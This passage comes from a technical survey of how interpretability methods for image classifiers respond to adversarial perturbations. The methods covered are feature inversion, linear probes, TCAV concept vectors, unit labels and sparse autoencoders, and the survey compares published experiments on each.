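where $\phi_k$ gives the activations at layer *k* and *δ* is the largest change to any pixel value, usually 10 of 255 brightness steps. Wiyatno and colleagues describe this as a reworking of the 2013 search for adversarial examples, with hidden activations as the target in place of the output. The main network was CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet.

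The altered image came much closer to the guide in late layers than in early ones. Its distance from the guide averaged 12% of the source's in the last hidden layer, but 66% in the second convolutional layer. The researchers also compared which units were active for the source and altered images. The table gives the number of units active for both images as a share of those active for either, along with the same figure for an ordinary attack aimed at a wrong class.

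| Layer | Altered to copy another image's activations | Altered to change the class |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 78% | 94% |
| Third convolutional | 60% | 85% |
| Fifth convolutional | 33% | 70% |
| Last hidden | 12% | 39% |

Pictures rebuilt by inverting early layers looked more like the source, and those rebuilt from later layers looked more like the guide. The switch usually began at the layer the search had targeted. When that was the third convolutional layer, the picture rebuilt from it was a mixture of the two images. Sabour and colleagues did not score the pictures, so the evidence is visual, but inversion does seem to have tracked the internal change layer by layer.

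The alterations changed the predicted class. The guide images came from other classes, and in a test of 100 random pairs, no altered image kept its source's class and 95 took the guide's. A method that returned a typical picture of the predicted class would therefore have produced a different picture too, although it would not have reproduced the particular guide.

*FDA Feature Disruptive Attack* (2019) gives better evidence that inversion reflects more than the predicted class. It inverted the deep activations of ordinary adversarial examples and found that they still held high-level information about the original image, even though the class had changed. This fits the right-hand column of the table, where an ordinary attack leaves many more of the original units on.

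Inversion is a reasonable way to find out what kind of image normally produces a set of activations, but a poor way to recover the actual input. In one of Sabour and colleagues' examples, an altered photograph of a car had almost the same activations as a photograph of a dog. Inverting the altered car's activations produced a dog-like picture, even though the altered car itself matches them exactly. This is presumably because the penalty used in the search favours smooth, natural images over finely tuned pixel changes.

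The search also worked on untrained networks. The altered images again reached 12% of the original distance in the last hidden layer with random orthonormal weights, and 26% with ordinary random weights. Experimenters who use a randomised network as a control can therefore design a separate perturbation for it.

### Inversion with the class held

The simplest class-preserving version would use a source and a guide that the network already puts in the same class, such as a photograph of geese on grass and another of geese on water. In every network tested, the altered image took the guide's class in at least 95% of cases, so most of these images should keep their class, but each would need to be checked.

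Two images of the same class tend to have similar activations, so inversion has a smaller difference to show when the guide and source share a class. In the original experiment, only 8% of the altered images were closer to their source in the last hidden layer than two images of the source's class are on average. Inversion has therefore succeeded mostly on larger changes than a same-class guide would produce. The guide should also differ from the source in something a blurry reconstruction can show, such as the background.

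A stricter version would hold every logit. If $a_s$ and $a_g$ are the last hidden layer's activations for the source and guide, and *N* projects onto the null space of the final weights, the search could aim for

$$a_t = a_s + N(a_g-a_s).$$

This target keeps the part of the difference that the final layer ignores and drops the rest. In AlexNet, that layer's null space has at least 3,096 of the 4,096 dimensions, so much of the difference may survive. Some entries of $a_t$ may be negative, which a ReLU layer cannot produce, and the search will only approach the target. The logits therefore need checking at the end.

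Sabour and colleagues tried neither version, but they found that the search was less reliable for handwritten characters and low-resolution images, where they sometimes had to raise the budget until traces of the guide became visible. Full-size photographs are therefore a better place to start than CIFAR-10. Replacing the network with a linear approximation around the source also worked poorly, and the altered image stayed at 80% or more of the original distance from the guide.

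### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier trained on a layer's activations to detect one property, such as stripes. Its score is *w*ᵀ*a* + *b*, where *a* is the list of activations and *w* and *b* are learned. If a perturbation changes the activations by Δ*a*, the score changes by exactly *w*ᵀΔ*a*.

A probe's score therefore depends only on the part of the internal change that lies along the probe's direction. In a layer of 2,048 units, a change in a random direction typically has only about 2% of its length along the probe's direction. An experimenter can easily design a large internal change that leaves the score fixed, so an unchanged score is very weak evidence that the layer has not changed.

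A probe's score can change even when the logits stay the same. Suppose the margin is $a_1+a_2$ and a probe for stripes computes $a_1-a_2$. If the activations go from (3, 1) to (1, 3), the margin stays at 4 but the probe's score goes from 2 to −2. In ResNet-50's last hidden layer, at least 1,048 of the 2,048 directions have no effect on the logits, and a randomly chosen probe direction would have about half its squared length in those directions. A real probe could have much less, particularly if the property it detects helps to separate the classes.

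When the score does change, it correctly measures the change along *w*. That change may no longer indicate "stripes", because the probe learned the link between *w* and stripes from ordinary images.

### Concept vectors

A concept activation vector is a probe's direction, pointing towards the side that has the property. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced a way to use it, called TCAV, which measures how much a concept such as stripes contributes to a class such as zebra. For an image *x*, the sensitivity is

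$$S(x)=\nabla h\big(a(x)\big)^\top v,$$

where *a*(*x*) is the list of activations at the chosen layer, *h* is the rest of the network up to the class's logit, and *v* is the concept vector. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which *S* is positive.

The activations enter this formula only through the gradient, so it behaves very differently from a probe. The two small networks P and Q from the earlier discussion of fair tests show the difference. In this example, the concept is the first hidden unit, so *v* = (1, 0).

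| | P before | P after | Q before | Q after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden activations | 5.1, 4.9 | 4.9, 5.1 | 0.02, 0 | 0, 0.02 |
| Probe score | 5.1 | 4.9 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Sensitivity of A's logit | 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The probe's output follows the activations, changing slightly in P and dropping to zero in Q. The sensitivity drops to zero in P after a 4% change, but stays the same in Q even though the unit has switched off.

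The failure in Q occurs whenever everything after the chosen layer is linear, because the gradient is then the same for every image. In the last hidden layer of ResNet-50, no perturbation can therefore change a logit's sensitivity, and the TCAV score must be either 0% or 100%. This test should use an earlier layer.

In a small experiment, the 2017 paper used a single gradient step to make the network classify other pictures as zebras, then compared their TCAV scores for stripes with those of real zebras. The attack changed the pictures' predicted class, but the distributions of scores still differed when both groups were classified as zebras, so the scores did not merely reflect the predicted class. The groups also looked different to begin with, so the difference in scores cannot be attributed to a hidden change alone.

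### Attacks on the concept examples

Most later attacks on TCAV alter the examples that define the concept and leave the classified images unchanged. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2021) altered pictures of striped textures by at most 8 brightness steps per pixel, choosing changes that moved the pictures' activations towards the average activations of 1,000 unrelated images. They then computed the concept vector from the altered pictures and applied it to unaltered zebra photographs. They measured average sensitivity instead of the share of positive values, and the table gives the results for two layers of InceptionV1.

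| Striped textures | Layer mixed3a | Layer mixed3b |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| With Gaussian noise | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Attacked at the same layer | 0.29 | 0.39 |

In the next two layers, noise lowered the score by at most 0.02, while every version of the attack reduced it to 0.44 or less. The researchers do not give the size of the noise, so it may not have been the same size as the attack. Perturbations made for InceptionV1 also lowered the score in a MobileNetV2 and in all but one of the tested blocks of a vision transformer.

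Nobody had changed the zebra photographs, so the network's activations and predicted class for them stayed the same. The report about zebras still changed, because the concept vector had shifted with a real change in the activations for the textures. In a test with class-preserving perturbations, the experimenter should compute the concept vector once from clean examples and keep it fixed.

Brown and Kvinge also tried to detect the corrupted vectors with feature visualisation, which searches for an image that strongly activates a chosen unit or direction. Apart from some odd colours, the images for the corrupted and original vectors looked similar. The method therefore missed a change in the direction it was supposed to depict, although Brown and Kvinge call the experiment small.

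*GCAV* (2025) shows that the weakness remains. It altered a set of dotted textures to make their activations resemble those of striped ones. In one layer of GoogleNet (InceptionV1), the TCAV score for "dotted" in zebras rose from 0.52 to 0.96. Averaged over layers, the score rose by 62%, compared with 43% for the paper's own method, which combines concept vectors from several layers.

*Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) identifies the choice of example images without the concept as another source of instability. One common way to compute the vector is to subtract the average activations of these images from those of the images with the concept. Suppose the concept average is (3, 1). If the other average is (1, 1), the vector is (2, 0), and if it is (3, 0), the vector is (0, 1). For an image with gradient (1, −1), the sensitivity is 2 with the first set and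 −1 with the second, although the network and the image are the same.

Their formula also shows how the vector's variance depends on the number of examples. With 40 concept images and 50 others, each entry of the vector has a standard deviation about 0.21 times that of the activations, if both sets vary equally. *Adversarial TCAV* (2020) reports that TCAV's performance varies considerably with the random seed alone. Repeat runs with new random examples are therefore a necessary control, and Brown and Kvinge used 70 sets of random examples.

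Schnoor and colleagues also demonstrate an attack, but it alters the concept vector directly in activation space and doesn't perturb any images. They leave a general study of robustness to later work. Brown and Kvinge suggest attacking the classified images as a further step, and a class-preserving test would begin with such attacks.

### Labels for single units

Some researchers describe a hidden unit by looking at the images that activate it most. If nearly all of those images show a bird's head, the researchers call the unit a "bird head detector".

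In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) tested whether such labels still hold when images are attacked. They altered each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images ten times, once towards each of the ten classes to which the networks assigned the lowest probabilities, and so produced 500,000 attacked images. Each search for an altered image targeted AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 together. The attacks deliberately changed the predicted class, and all three networks had an accuracy below 1% on the attacked images.

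For each unit, they then compared the 500 real images and the 5,000 attacked images that activated it most. One VGG-16 unit responded to bird heads in real photographs. Among the attacked images, it responded to many kinds of objects, most of which the network misclassified as birds, but not to attacked photographs of real birds.

To test this over many units, the researchers scored each unit's specificity by how closely related the classes of its top real images were. Five volunteers agreed with this score in 84% to 89% of 2,000 pairwise comparisons. As specificity increased, the content of a unit's top attacked images matched its label less, and their target classes matched it more.

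The internal change was large. In ResNet-18's last convolutional layer, the attacked images were 1.34 times as far from real images of their original class as those real images were from one another. The ratio was 1.26 for VGG-16 and 1.07 for AlexNet. The attack changed the units' activations, so the label was the part of the report that became wrong.

Dong and colleagues conclude that these units do not really detect objects but respond to patches typical of the output class. The experiment's design makes it hard to be sure of this. An attack that targets "bird" will increase the activation of units that support that class, and a bird-head unit is probably one of them. The unit would then activate along with the prediction "bird" regardless of what it normally detects.

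Changing an image without changing its predicted class could separate the two explanations. The experimenter would slightly alter a photograph of a truck to raise the activation of the unit labelled "bird head" while the network still predicted "truck". If small changes can do this, the label is unreliable even when the network does not predict a bird. If they rarely can, the unit may be closely tied to the prediction.

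The researchers also retrained the networks on attacked images, adding a penalty for differences between an image's activations and those of its attacked copy. Afterwards, the same units responded to similar content in the original and attacked images, and the distance ratios fell to 0.98 or 0.99. Accuracy on ordinary images dropped by 2 to 5 percentage points. As with attribution maps, retraining does not fix the labels of the original network.

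### Sparse autoencoders

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to get round this by rewriting a layer's activations as a longer list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. With *h* as the activations, it computes

$$z=\varphi(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}},$$

where *φ* sets most entries to zero and training makes $\hat h$ close to *h*. People then label the features in much the same way as they label units.

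The most detailed test used language models, so it concerns text and not images. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) changed or added one token (a word or part of a word) in sentences of roughly 5 to 30 tokens. They searched for the token that would change the autoencoder's features most, or make them resemble those of an unrelated sentence. They tested Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B, with 200 pairs of sentences for each combination of model, autoencoder and dataset.

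The changes were large. After a search that aimed only to disrupt the features, only about 20% to 30% of the most active ones were still among the most active. A search aimed at an unrelated sentence could nearly double the overlap with that sentence's features. Searches that targeted individual features could manipulate more than 60% of them, and about 90% when the goal was to switch a feature off. They could not switch on the features with the lowest activations unless those features were already known to be active on another sentence. Many of these features may never activate.

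As a control, Li and colleagues had another language model replace one word with a synonym. Between 66% and 73% of the most active features stayed the same, and none of the selected features switched on or off. A designed token changes the list of most active features much more than this ordinary rewording does.

Li and colleagues also say that the attacks hardly affected the language model's own activations, which would mean that the autoencoder exaggerates small changes. Their main evidence comes from linear probes for broad properties, such as whether a prompt is harmful or a review is positive. After the attacks, the probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often. They also had the models summarise the altered sentences, and the summaries rarely mentioned the new token.

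Neither check measures how much the activations change, and a probe's answer can stay the same even when they change a lot. The features depend only on *h*, so *h* must have changed, but by an unknown amount. The researchers also did not require the model's output to stay the same, which would be the nearest equivalent of a fixed class.

A method that lists the most active features can overreact, because the list can change completely after a tiny shift. Suppose four features have values of 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, and *φ* keeps the top two. If the first two fall by 0.02 and the others rise by 0.02, the new list shares no features with the old one, although the vector of values has changed by only 2% of its length. Reporting the relative change in *h* alongside the overlap would show how much of the effect comes from such near ties.

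### Sparse autoencoders for images

In *Concept-SAE*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a modified autoencoder on a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. Some of its features correspond to named concepts such as "beard". Each of these features has a score between 0 and 1 for whether its concept is present, and the researchers trained these scores using labels from other models. The remaining features work like ordinary sparse autoencoder features.

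One study attacked images with FGSM and used entropy to measure how uncertain the concept scores became. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs that the network sorts by gender, the average entropy in the transformer's fourth layer rose from 0.22 to 0.38. On ImageNet the pattern was less regular, and the entropy fell in the two earliest layers recorded.

The researchers do not report separate results for images that kept their class, but their CelebA figures allow an estimate. Using this uncertainty alone to detect attacked images gave an AUC of 97.4% for the transformer and 94.0% for the ResNet. The transformer still classified 70% of attacked images correctly, and the ResNet 40%. If both measurements used the same attack, and the correctly classified images had kept their class, the AUC for those images must have been at least 96% for the transformer and 85% for the ResNet.

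The concept scores therefore probably change in many images whose class does not. We don't know whether they change by the right amount, because Ding and colleagues compared concept scores between layers without reporting how far the activations had moved, and did not include matched noise. The scores also come from supervised training, so they are more like the outputs of probes than the features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The paper gives no attack results for the unsupervised features.

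### Two neighbouring cases

Someone can also mislead an interpretability method by altering the network's weights. For instance, they could retrain a network so that feature visualisation gives an innocent-looking picture for some unit while the predictions barely change. The output stays the same, as it does with a class-preserving perturbation, but the comparison is between two networks instead of two images. Such a test shows whether a visualisation reflects what a unit does on ordinary images, but not whether a method's result changes when one network processes two similar images differently.

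Model metamers are images that produce nearly the same activations as a natural image at some layer but look quite unlike it to people. This reverses the usual case, in which the image hardly changes but the activations do. If the activations match exactly, any method that reads only that layer must give the same result for both images, and giving the same result would be correct. Sabour and colleagues' altered car is nearly a metamer of the dog, since the two look nothing alike but have similar activations in the last hidden layer. The altered car is also an example of the usual case, because it looks almost the same as the original car but has very different activations.

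### How the methods compare

None of these experiments deliberately kept an image classifier's prediction fixed while changing the activations that produced it. The table lists how each experiment affected the class of the images it examined.

| Method | Experiment | Predicted class | Change in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature inversion | Sabour and colleagues | Changed | Followed the activations, judged by eye |
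| Concept vectors | Brown and Kvinge | Held, since the images were untouched | Large, with no internal change in those images |
| Unit labels | Dong and colleagues | Changed | Activations moved, and labels no longer fitted the images |
| Sparse autoencoder, text | Li and colleagues | No equivalent held | Large, with the size of the internal change unknown |
| Sparse autoencoder, images | Ding and colleagues | Held for some images | Clear, with the size of the internal change unknown |

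Feature inversion has the strongest evidence that it tracks internal changes, and adding a same-class guide to this working procedure would be a fairly small change. Linear probes need less of this testing because their response can be calculated from their weights, but covering a layer would take a great many probes. TCAV scores clearly change too much when the example images change. These studies have not tested how the scores respond to a perturbed zebra image, and the formula allows them to jump or stay fixed, depending on the layer. The missing measurement for sparse autoencoders is easy to make, since anyone who computes the features already has the activations.
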